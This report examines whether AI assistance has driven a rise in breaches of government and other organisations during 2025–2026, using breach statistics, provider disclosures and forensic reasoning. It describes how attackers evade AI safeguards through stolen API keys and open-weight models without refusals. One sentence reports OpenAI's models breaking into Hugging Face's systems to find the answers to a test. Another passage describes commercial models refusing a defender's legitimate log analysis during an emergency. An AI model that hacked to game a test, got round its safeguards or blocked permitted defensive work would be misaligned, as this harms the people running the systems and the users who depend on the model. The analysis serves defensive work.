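The broadest figures come from Verizon, an American telecoms company that pools records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurance brokers and firms that investigate break-ins. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Excluding mistakes and misuse by insiders, 31 per cent of these breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in, ahead of stolen credentials.

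These data end about two months before the Mexican intruder's first break-ins and almost a year before the government breaches of autumn 2026. In its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon acknowledges that the data predate the latest models and also claims that AI is shrinking the time defenders have "from months to mere hours". The report's chapter on AI doesn't measure that time, so the claim needs other evidence.

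Part of the rise from 20 to 31 per cent may come from a change in what Verizon collects. It added contributors and gathered more data in bulk from large, publicly known extortion and espionage campaigns, in which one group often uses one flaw against hundreds of organisations. Suppose the old sources would have produced 100 breaches, 20 of them through an exploited vulnerability, and bulk collection adds 16 victims of a single campaign. The share rises to 36 out of 116, or 31 per cent, with no change in the original 100 breaches. Verizon did not estimate how much of the actual rise came from the change in collection.

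The share of breaches that began with stolen credentials fell from 22 to 13 per cent, but this too partly reflects a change in definition. Verizon began counting "pretexting", in which an attacker talks someone into helping, as a separate way in, and without that change the figure would have been 16 per cent. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39 per cent of breaches, more than any other method on Verizon's list.

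Defenders also got slower. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and Verizon checked how organisations dealt with the ones found on their systems. They fully fixed 26 per cent in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation had 16 of these vulnerabilities to deal with, up from 11. That alone would let more attackers in, even if no attacker had ever opened a chatbot. (AI may have helped to lengthen the list, of course, but Verizon's figures can't show whether it did.)

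Many of the flaws are also old. Attackers were exploiting nearly half of the catalogued vulnerabilities almost every day, and four in five of those dated from before 2024. An AI assistant saves attackers little effort in writing exploits for flaws that have had working exploits for years. It could still save them effort in finding organisations that never fixed those flaws.

### The figures for governments

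Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports 3,634 incidents in public administration, of which 2,410 were breaches. Of the breaches, 40 per cent began with exploited vulnerabilities, 20 per cent with phishing and 8 per cent with credential abuse. The 40 per cent is above the overall average but not unusual, since the figure was 38 per cent in manufacturing and 42 per cent in retail.

Insiders caused 44 per cent of the public-sector breaches, an unusually high share. Many of these were letters and emails sent to the wrong person, a common mistake when an organisation writes to the whole population. If the 40 per cent figure for exploited vulnerabilities excludes mistakes and insider misuse, as Verizon's overall figure does, then exploited vulnerabilities started only about 22 per cent of all public-sector breaches (0.56 × 0.40). Easier exploit development could affect that 22 per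 cent but not the number of misdirected messages.

It is tempting to look for a trend in the number of government breaches. Two earlier editions, Verizon's *Public Administration (NAISC 92)* from 2023 and Verizon's *Public Administration (NAICS 92)* (2024), show why this is a bad idea:

| Edition | Incidents | Breaches | Breaches involving insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,273 | 584 | 30% |
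| 2024 | 12,217 | 1,085 | 59% |
| 2026 | 3,634 | 2,410 | 44% |

Incidents nearly quadrupled in a year, then fell almost to their starting level by 2026, while breaches rose in both later editions to about four times the 2023 figure. Changes in who sends Verizon data and what they have to report could easily produce that pattern, but no change in attackers' tools would.

Casework from a single firm avoids some of these problems, but the sample is smaller and less representative. In Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026), public administration tied with health care as the sector attackers targeted most. It first topped the ranking in the third quarter of 2025. This is consistent with governments having become more attractive or easier targets, but the ranking also depends on which organisations hire Talos.

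### Mostly well-known techniques

Verizon also worked with Anthropic to study 793 users Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and February 2026. Most of them are probably behind the 832 banned accounts discussed earlier, so the study is a second analysis of that evidence, not a confirmation of it.

The median user sought help with about 15 ATT&CK techniques. To gauge how unusual these were, Verizon counted how many pieces of malware or attack software in MITRE's catalogue already used each technique. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling techniques that defenders already knew how to detect, but added that this conclusion might be out of date by the time it was read.

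The measure is sensible, but it shows almost nothing about exploit development. ATT&CK has a single technique for exploiting an internet-facing system, whether the flaw has been public for ten years or the attacker has just discovered it. A zero-day produced with Claude would therefore count as a well-known technique. The measure also doesn't capture effort. Fifty-five existing programs may do the same job, but an attacker still has to find one, get it running and adapt it to the target, and assistants are good at that sort of work.

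Phishing provides a better test of whether AI help leads to more break-ins. Of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, 44 per cent were phishing and 32 per cent were exploitation of vulnerabilities. Yet phishing began 16 per cent of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon took this as a sign that better-written emails had not made attackers more successful against organisations. That is plausible, though the number of breaches that begin with phishing still rises when the total does. The comparison looks worse for defenders on vulnerabilities, because attackers sought AI help to exploit them and the share of breaches that began that way rose.

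### How soon do attackers use a new flaw?

The most direct statistic on exploit development is the time between the publication of a vulnerability and its first known use in an attack. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 put this at three days on average for high-severity flaws in the third quarter of 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the same research.

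The two figures are hard to reconcile if they cover the same set of flaws. The 29 per cent that took more than a week would add at least two days to the average, so the other 71 per cent would have to average under a day and a half to keep the overall average at three days. More likely, the three-day figure covers only the severe flaws, or the "average" is a median.

Analysts calculate the interval by subtracting the publication date from the date of the first evidence of an attack. This sounds simple, but several things can shorten the result without attackers getting any faster:

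- Only exploited flaws count. Most published vulnerabilities never turn up in an attack at all, so three days is not how long a typical flaw lasts.
- Slow cases arrive late. If attackers use four flaws after 1, 3, 5 and 200 days, the true average is about 52 days. An analyst who writes the report at the end of the quarter sees only the first three cases and gets an average of 3 days.
- Zero-days can pull the average down a long way, because attackers used them before publication. Two flaws exploited after 10 days and one exploited 14 days early average 2 days.
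- Better monitoring finds the first attack sooner.

Even a real fall in the interval may not be due to AI, because the interval was falling well before assistants could write a decent exploit. Security researchers were already publishing detailed explanations of new flaws, often with sample code. Attackers could compare a program before and after an update to see what had changed, and could scan the whole internet for vulnerable machines within hours. Ransomware also gave criminals a good reason to hurry. In Verizon's reports, the share of breaches that start with a vulnerability had been climbing since the 2024 edition, which covers attacks from late 2022 and 2023. OpenAI judged in early 2024 that GPT-4 gave attackers only small gains, so that early part of the climb must have had other causes.

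If attackers once took thirty days to exploit a flaw and now take three, further advances in AI can save them at most three more days. The average could then level off even if AI let them exploit far more flaws, so the number of flaws exploited is probably the better measure from now on.

Rapid7 saw AI in only 8 per cent of the incidents it tracked that quarter. It concluded that people still ran most attacks and that attackers were adopting agentic AI more slowly than the technology was advancing. The 8 per cent is more likely too low than too high, because an exploit drafted with an assistant may look like any other by the time it reaches the victim. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was behind most attacks in the summer of 2026.

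### The summer and autumn of 2026

Several counts reached records in the third quarter of 2026. Comparitech, a company that tracks ransomware, counted 2,627 claimed attacks, according to *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026). These claims come from the criminals themselves, who have good reason to exaggerate.

British organisations reported a record 1,371 cyber incidents to the data protection regulator between July and September, according to official figures cited in *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (Martin, 2026). These figures are more reliable than a gang's claims about its own attacks. But the previous record was set in 2023, when attackers had chatbots but no useful agents, so a very high count does not require AI.

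The most suggestive figure for exploit development comes from Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026). Among ransomware cases where investigators could tell how the attacker got in, the share that began with an exploited external service doubled from 14 per cent in the second quarter to 28 per cent in the third. Reported ransomware incidents rose by 38 per cent over the same period. If both figures applied to the same cases, for every 100 attacks in the second quarter there were 138 in the third, and those that began with an exploited service rose from 14 to about 39. That would account for roughly two-thirds of the increase.

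Easier exploit development would produce this pattern, but so would a large supply of new vulnerabilities. Beazley Security also counted 36,962 vulnerabilities published in the quarter, about 400 a day. A few serious ones in popular products can double a firm's figure for a quarter.

Most of the 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed reported a dramatic increase in breaches in October 2026. Many put the increase at 30 to 100 per cent, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), which carries the Reuters story. Some firms compared October with the same period in 2025 and others with the rest of 2026, so their figures are not directly comparable. Guy Segal, the head of the Israeli firm Sygnia, said the firm turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the whole first half of the year.

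EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026), which seems to draw on the same survey, gives figures for individual firms:

| Firm | Change from October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks |
| Kroll | +72% |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | About +67% each |
| LevelBlue | +60% |
| Rapid7 | +41% |
| Booz Allen | +27% |
| Sophos, Huntress | Little change |

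The median rise in cases among these ten firms is a little over 60 per cent, which is large, but growth was already normal. The British security company NCC Group counted 341 ransomware attacks worldwide in October 2023 and 486 in October 2024 (NCC Group (2024)), then 594 in October 2025 (NCC Group (2025)). These are annual increases of 43 and 22 per cent, an average of about 32 per cent. If breaches in general had grown at that rate, a firm would have expected 132 cases in October 2026 for every 100 a year earlier. The median was about 163, or 23 per cent more than expected.

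October is often a busy month, which also complicates comparisons with the rest of 2026. NCC Group's October count was 19 per cent higher than September's in 2024 and 41 per cent higher in 2025.

### What else could have filled the firms' diaries

The count is also unreliable because victims who are turned away by one firm may be counted again by another. If 100 victims each call one firm, and 50 are turned away and call a second, the industry logs 150 requests. This probably affects the firms that count requests more than those that count attacks. The cloud security company Wiz, for instance, reported three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches, and after weeks of frightening headlines some of those suspicions must have been wrong.

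A shared event could also have hit many firms at once. On 21 October, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP. AI added to October's workload in this case because researchers used it to find the flaws, and it would have done so even if no attacker had used AI. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) names both causes in its title, which seems fair. Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) reports only a coincidence in its title, but its summary attributes the increase in reported incidents to AI.

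For AI to account for the whole 41 per cent increase in Rapid7's figures, it would have had to be decisive in 41 of every 141 incidents, or roughly 29 per cent. In the previous quarter the company saw AI in 8 per cent. AI use may have jumped in October, when ARTEX was spreading fast, and Rapid7 surely misses some cases. But unless AI use rose several-fold in a few weeks or Rapid7 missed most of it, something else caused a good part of the increase.

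Christiaan Beek, a Rapid7 vice-president, disputed that AI-assisted hacking had overrun defenders. He said that minor intrusions were becoming more common while the number of the company's serious cases was flat. This is roughly what one would expect if AI made it easier to break into systems but helped less after that, or if defenders were catching intruders earlier.

The best hint in the other direction is an anecdote from Segal, who said that an extortion group told an American company to wait before paying because the group was too busy and would come back later. If breaking in had become easier but negotiating had not, gangs would develop this kind of backlog. But this is only one gang, and what gangs tell the companies they extort is unreliable.

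Security firms have a commercial interest in alarming figures, which makes their sceptical findings more credible. Sophos' review of attackers' behaviour, *Nowhere, man* (2026), concluded that the hype about AI "didn’t deliver a sea change for practical defense". Attackers could still have gained from AI without changing what defenders need to do. Faster attacks, for example, may require the same patches and monitoring, only sooner.

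### Which patterns would point to AI?

Total counts of breaches and cybercrime will probably never be enough to tell whether AI assistants have an effect, because too many other things push them up. Comparing cases that AI should affect with cases that it shouldn't would be much more informative.

Some vulnerabilities come with a published sample exploit, which attackers can copy. Others come only with a short description, and the attacker has to work out the rest. An assistant should save far more effort on the second kind. Suppose attackers took 5 days to use a flaw with sample code and 20 days without, and that two years later they take 4 days and 8. Better scanning and greedier gangs would speed up both groups, so the 20 per cent fall in the first group is a rough guide to what would have happened anyway. It would have brought the second group down to 16 days. The other 8 days would be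 a reasonable estimate of the effect of AI. (It would be too low if AI also wrote the sample exploits, or sped up attackers who already had them.)

The British regulator's data allow an easier check. Of the 4,604 incidents in its record quarter, 3,233 were unrelated to hacking, such as emails sent to the wrong recipient, so attackers' use of AI would not explain them. If these incidents rose as fast as the cyber incidents, organisations are probably just reporting more. If they stayed level, the rise in cyber incidents is more likely to be real, though this would not show that AI caused it.

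Cybercrime forums, where offenders trade tools and stolen access, would be another source of evidence. Demand for ready-made exploits should fall if beginners can get working ones from an assistant, and the price of access to breached networks should fall if more people can break in. Police raids and scams also affect these prices, so a one-month drop in a single market would prove little.

In the public sector, the effect should be easiest to see in breaches of small organizations. Intelligence services already had reason to spend time attacking foreign ministries, so a rise in those attacks could have many causes. If breaches of small bodies such as rural water districts rose much faster than breaches of ministries, and mostly through forgotten systems with old flaws, lower attacker effort would be the most natural explanation. Verizon's published figures group both kinds of victim together,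 so they can't show this difference.

Investigators could also record AI use consistently by checking a random sample of incidents for the same signs. Official counts are small so far. EconoTimes reports that Switzerland has confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded. These confirmed cases cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many other incidents the Swiss authorities checked.

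## Do refusals, bans and restricted access put the effort back?

AI companies try to stop attackers from using their products to save effort. Their models refuse some requests, automatic monitors look for misuse, staff close accounts, and the companies offer their models' strongest hacking abilities only to customers whose identity and work they have checked. These measures slow some attackers down, but nobody has measured by how much. Attackers can also avoid them by downloading a model that its maker can't monitor or switch off.

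### Refusals, monitoring and bans

The model itself is trained to refuse certain requests. Separate software monitors what users ask for. Guru and colleagues report that on Anthropic's most capable models, this software now blocks some requests immediately, including those for ransomware or mass data theft. A ban usually comes later, once the company has worked out what an account's owner is doing.

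There is little evidence on the effect of refusals. Refusals made RAND's volunteers less efficient, but the intruder in Mexico was running commands on a government server about 40 minutes after the first refusal. Neither case shows how many attackers refusals turn away, because an attacker who gives up at the first refusal leaves no break-in to investigate. A trial could measure the effect on effort by giving half of the volunteers a model with its safeguards on and the other half the same model with them off, but none of the trials described earlier did this.

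How much a ban slows an attacker depends mostly on how quickly the AI company imposes it. Suppose an attacker needs 24 hours to get working again after losing an account. If the company takes three weeks to notice the misuse, the attacker loses one day in 22, or less than 5 per cent of the time. If the company takes two hours, the attacker loses 24 of every 26 hours and will probably look for another tool.

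### Access for verified defenders

A town's security officer who tests an exploit on the town's own server asks a model for much the same thing as an attacker would, so AI companies check who is asking.

OpenAI introduced its vetted-access scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It later added a model that refuses legitimate security work less often, and planned to admit thousands of people and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that, since June, approved security companies have also been able to build OpenAI's models into what they sell.

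In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, and it later decided to add about 150 more, including power and water operators (Digital Watch's *Anthropic expands AI cybersecurity programme for critical infrastructure*). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is open to other defenders and has had three tiers since October. Individuals can get only the Defense Access tier. For the highest tier, Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation in depth.

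One case suggests that these restrictions stop people. A Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and a campaign from the same infrastructure attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed. But Anthropic is more likely to know about failed attempts than about any that succeeded unnoticed, so this case is weak evidence of how often the restrictions work.

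### Why were there no Fable or Mythos cases?

Anthropic's September 2026 report says that the attackers in its cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company says it found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable classes of model, and that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The absence of known cases does not by itself show that the safeguards worked.

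Restricted access is enough to explain why no attackers in these cases used Mythos. The cases run from December 2025 to August 2026. No outside organisation had the model for the first four months, and only a small, vetted group had it after that. Attackers would probably not have used Mythos even if it had had no safeguards.

Fable is a better test because ordinary customers could buy access to it. It was on sale by mid-July, when the AI company Hugging Face tried to use it, so attackers could have used it for at least six weeks before the period ended. That is still a short time, especially as investigators need time to find a case and write it up. The report's cyber section also describes only six groups. If one group in ten had been using Fable, a random sample of six would include no Fable users about 53 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 6). These six were not a random sample,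 because Anthropic picked its most notable cases.

Undetected use is also possible, and Anthropic can't count any cases it missed. It found one case of illicit distillation (training another model on a model's answers) involving the Fable or Mythos class, so at least one misuser had reached these models.

Attackers may also simply not have needed anything better, since cheaper models were good enough to break into government networks.

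The best outside evidence that Fable's safeguards block anything comes from Hugging Face, whose security team they blocked during an emergency. The safeguards are evidently strict, but it is harder to say whether they have also stopped criminals. Fable's recent release and restricted access probably explain most of the absence of known criminal use so far. Anthropic could help by publishing how many hacking requests it has blocked on Fable. A large number would suggest that attackers had tried and failed, while a very small one would suggest that they had hardly tried or that the monitors had missed them.

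### Stolen access keys

Companies that build AI into their software usually connect to the model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer and determines who pays. An attacker who steals the key can use the model under that customer's account.

According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key or use it in an attack, in which case the victim pays for the computing and the attack appears to come from the key's owner. All the keys in Anthropic's cases came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

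This weakens bans because the attacker may have no account to close. If a thief takes the key behind a county library's chatbot and uses it to survey a ministry, the AI company's records attribute the activity to the library. Cancelling the key blocks that use but also switches off the chatbot, and the thief may have other keys. One of the groups in the report automatically moved its work onto victims' keys as it obtained them.

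The clearest example is a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Working alone, the hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Both periods are much closer to the time the slow ban took in the earlier example than to the time the fast one took.

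The thefts also make it harder to establish who is responsible. The library did not attack the ministry, but it may have to prove that, and it may have been careless with its key. An investigator who traces an attack to a customer's account needs evidence from the customer's own systems to tell whether the customer is the attacker or another victim. The Chinese-linked groups that stole AI credentials with ARTEX posed the same problem.

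The price of stolen access partly reflects the trouble that bans cause criminals, who would have less reason to buy it if getting their own were free and safe. It also reflects the price of the AI, which can be expensive for someone running agents all day. Anthropic is phasing out API keys for members of its verification programme. Defense Access customers have until 15 December 2026 to stop using them, and until then each key expires after seven days.

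### Models that anyone can download

None of these measures works well on open-weight models. AISI explains that once a model's files are public, its maker can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and people can remove its safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in SaferAI's tests.

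An attacker who wants to avoid refusals can therefore switch to such a model. The safeguards on commercial products then set that attacker back by the difference in ability between the two models, plus the trouble of switching.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was about as good at hacking tasks as the best closed model had been six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated this gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates overlap, so they are not evidence that the gap widened between July and October.

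A study by Lyptus Research allows a rough conversion of the lag from months into effort. It measured the hacking tasks that models could do by how long a person would need to do them. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, that length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were also about 5.7 months behind closed ones. An attacker who switched from a closed model to an open one would therefore lose about one doubling. If the closed model could do tasks that take a person three hours, the open one could do tasks that take about an hour and a half.

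The gap may be larger than these estimates. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the general lag of open models by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would raise Epoch AI's estimate to about a year. The objection applies less to AISI's estimate, because AISI built its own cyber ranges.

The most recent comparison suggests a shorter lag. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight model had matched Mythos 5, a restricted model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four or five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Martin (2026) notes in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1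 Pro refused nothing and that each successful attack cost about $42. That is less than the hourly price of the professional testers in the university study described earlier.

Open-weight models can also develop exploits. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

Restricted access is useful if defenders spend the five-month delay fixing things. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) went a little too far when it argued in June that restricting access is more or less pointless. The organisations with early access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by the time Anthropic widened the programme. Five months is enough to patch most of a town hall's software, though not to replace a 40-year-old benefits system.

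### Moonshot's training filter

A company that publishes a model's weights can still choose what the model learns before release. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training while keeping the model's general programming skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company wanted to avoid publishing the weights of a model that was better at hacking than the best existing models.

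*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's results on a test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills and 33.3 per cent for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points). An attacker who moved from the old model to the new one still gained 47.7 points. This is roughly what we would expect if writing exploits mostly takes ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept.

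Even if the filter had worked better, it would have been of limited use on its own. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so an attacker who found Kimi K3.1 Pro too limited could use that instead. Filtering would add much to attackers' effort only if nearly every maker of a strong open-weight model did it.

### Defenders who get refused

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team first asked leading commercial models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The models' safeguards blocked the analysis because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have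 taken days.

(The intruder turned out to be OpenAI's own models, which were looking for the answers to a test that OpenAI was giving them, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).)

The refusals may have done Hugging Face little harm in the end, but its business is hosting open-weight models, and it had the staff and hardware to run a large one at short notice. A rural water district has neither, so the same safeguards could delay it for days without slowing an attacker who already uses GLM-5.2.

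Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to have it ready before an incident.

The companies have responded mainly by verifying users. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says its scheme is meant to reduce friction for defenders while preventing malware and data theft. Anthropic says anyone can use its ordinary models to review code, patch known problems and sort security alerts. It says professionals whose other work gets blocked should apply to its programme.

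This is a reasonable answer for a security team that plans ahead but a poor one in an emergency, because Anthropic aims to reply to applications within seven business days and some intruders need only hours. Many small public bodies also rely on contractors, whose verified access covers only their own systems. Using it on a customer's network requires separate approval from Anthropic.

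## What can a public-sector defender reasonably infer?

Defenders in public bodies almost never see an attacker's conversations with an AI assistant, so they rely on other people's reports and on what their own systems recorded. Each kind of evidence supports some conclusions, but readers easily draw others that it doesn't support.

| Evidence | Reasonable conclusion | Conclusion that goes too far | Question to ask |
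|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered attacker files | This attacker used AI for these tasks | Most attackers work this way | What would the attacker have done without AI? |
| Provider disclosures | Some customers misused the product in these ways | Misuse grew as fast as the bans did | Whom did the company fail to catch? |
| Official warnings | Attackers are using these tools on networks like ours | AI caused a particular breach | Did the agency see this itself, or is it citing a company? |
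| Trials with people | AI helped these volunteers by about this much | Criminals gain the same amount | How do the volunteers and their tools differ from today's attackers? |
| Tests of models alone | The model can do this task under these conditions | A beginner could do it to a defended ministry | What help did the testers give, and which defences did they leave out? |
| Breach statistics | Organisations are reporting more break-ins of this kind | AI caused the increase | What else changed, and who gains from blaming AI? |

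The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide for organisations that expect automated attacks, gives four figures for attackers' speed that defenders can use to practise asking these questions. The first is the three-hour figure discussed earlier. In 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. The fastest quarter of intrusions that one firm investigated that year reached data theft in 72 minutes. Attackers begin scanning for a new vulnerability 15 minutes after its announcement.

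The FBI credits the last three figures to two private firms, and the first to "reporting cited by" its own November alert. This supports the earlier suspicion that the three-hour figure came from a company. The 72-minute figure covers only the fastest quarter of cases, and Otto (2026) notes in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* that the bureau did not say how common the three-hour timetable was. Scanning for a flaw is also only an early step toward breaking in.

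The two figures from 2025 cover intrusions in general, with or without AI, from before ARTEX appeared. They show that some intruders were already very fast, but not how much of that speed came from AI. A defender can conclude from the guide that a response may have to begin within minutes, which is enough for planning.

Otto also writes that the breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, an American examinations body, have "all been linked to use of ARTEX". If so, the evidence that AI was used in the first two breaches is stronger than a coincidence of dates. But the link could have been made by an investigator with the attacker's files or by an official repeating a rumour, and a defender should find out which before counting either breach as a confirmed AI case.

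A breached ministry, like a company that sells security or AI products, can gain from saying that attackers used AI. The ministry looks better if the breach is attributed to AI than to a server it left unpatched for three years. Both can be true, so defenders should still ask about the server even when a statement says the attackers used AI.

### How do investigators establish that an attacker used AI?

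The methods differ a lot in strength. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. Recovered session logs. These show what the attacker asked for and which commands the agent ran. They are most convincing when an investigator finds the same commands, at the same times, in the victim's own logs. This also guards against an agent's false reports of success.
2. Provider records. The AI company can read the conversation just as directly, but it often can't see whether the attack worked, and outsiders can't check its account. If the attacker used a stolen key, the records also point to the wrong customer.
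3. Tools on the attacker's server. An ARTEX console at the address an attack came from shows that the attacker probably had the tool. It doesn't show which parts of the attack the tool carried out.
4. Pace and pattern. The victim's logs may show hundreds of attempts in a minute, or a failed request followed almost at once by a corrected one. Ordinary automated tools can do the first of these easily and the second to some extent.
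5. Code style. Long explanatory comments and tidy, numbered versions suggest an assistant, but many programmers write this way, and attackers copy code from people who used assistants for innocent reasons.

A small public body will usually have only the last two. CISA advises defenders to watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools, and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the system, because a framework may contact outside services while it works. A parking-permit server that suddenly starts sending data abroad deserves immediate attention. But people who break in by hand also disable security tools and send data out, so these signs are much better evidence of an intrusion than of AI use.

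### How much does a burst of activity show?

Suppose that 30 per cent of intrusions use AI agents, and that bursts of rapid activity appear in 90 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the others. (These numbers are invented.) Among 1,000 intrusions, the cases divide like this:

| | Burst | No burst | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| No AI agent | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

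Of the 690 cases with a burst in the first column, 270 involved an AI agent. So when an investigator sees a burst, the probability that the attacker used an agent is 270 ÷ 690, or 39 per cent. That is 9 percentage points higher than before the burst was seen, but the attacker still probably didn't use one. This probability is different from the 90 per cent chance that an attack using an agent produces a burst.

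In this example, the absence of a burst is more informative. Only 30 of the 310 quiet intrusions used an agent, so the probability that an agent was involved falls from 30 per cent to about 10.

The answer depends heavily on the true starting probability, which nobody knows. If a defender starts from the 8 per cent of incidents in which Rapid7 saw AI, a burst would raise the probability that AI was used only to about 12 per cent.

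Combining weak signs helps only modestly. Suppose investigators also find heavily commented scripts, which turn up in 60 per cent of intrusions with AI agents and 40 per cent of the rest. If the two signs are independent within each group, 162 of the AI cases and 168 of the others would show both, so the probability that an intrusion with both signs involved an agent would be 49 per cent, or about even. The probability would be lower if the same attackers tend to produce both signs for some reason other than AI, such as a habit of automating everything.

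By contrast, a recovered session log is strong evidence that the attacker used AI, because such logs rarely turn up otherwise. If investigators recovered logs in 6 of the 300 AI cases and in none of the other 700, they could be confident that those six attackers used AI, but they would learn nothing about the remaining 294.

### Which decisions don't depend on the answer?

A defender can make most urgent decisions without knowing whether the attacker used AI. Suppose a town's permit portal is behaving strangely at night. Taking it offline until morning would cost the town $2,000, while leaving a real intruder alone would cost $100,000. If going offline would stop the intruder, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above 2 per cent (2,000 ÷ 100,000), whether or not the intruder is using an AI agent.

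Whether the attacker used an AI agent could affect a town's response indirectly, since an agent might do the damage sooner and leave less time to decide. But the town can't find out early enough for the answer to help, and it has to plan for a fast attacker anyway. Resetting stolen passwords, saving the logs, fixing the vulnerability and warning the people whose data was taken are the right steps whether the intruder was a person, an agent or both.

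Some later decisions do depend on whether AI was involved. A town that suspects a commercial assistant was used can ask the AI company to preserve its records and stop the misuse, which is worth trying even at a probability of 39 per cent because asking takes so little effort. A press release that blames AI or an entry in national statistics needs much better evidence. A council should also be wary of buying a product to "stop AI attacks" because of one evening of unusual activity.

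### What do CISA and the FBI advise?

CISA's alert on attack frameworks recommends measures that are much older than the frameworks. The FBI has added Countershift, a 90-day campaign that began on 30 November 2026. It is open to county governments, police departments and utilities as well as large companies (Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*). The campaign pairs each of six changes in attackers' methods with a defensive action. Its subjects include automated attacks, stolen software credentials, tampered updates, impersonation, and AI tools connected to sensitive systems.

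Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the view of Britain's NCSC that established good practice can prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. This is a reason to stick to familiar measures, though a town hall may not be able to afford all of them.

Reducing exposure, which means taking systems off the public internet where possible, mainly helps against attackers who can check many systems. Suppose a county has 40 systems online, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of containing an easy way in. A person who checks only the five most obvious has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one, while a framework that checks all 40 has a 55 per cent chance. If the county takes 30 of them offline, the framework's chance falls to 18 per cent, however easy searching becomes. Forgotten systems are the best to remove, since few people will miss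 them.

Defenders can respond to faster attacks by patching the riskiest flaws first. In June, CISA (2026) issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme for approving cloud services, lists the directive's four criteria as public exposure, known exploitation, how easily an attack can be automated, and technical impact. According to CyberScoop, if a flaw meets all four, agencies must fix it within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in.

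That check is important because three days may be too slow. Rapid7's average time from publication to exploitation was also three days for severe flaws, so an agency that uses its full allowance may well fix some of them after attackers have begun exploiting them. Even so, three days is far shorter than the 43-day median that Verizon found for fixing flaws known to be under attack. The directive also lets agencies postpone minor fixes, since they can't do everything at once.

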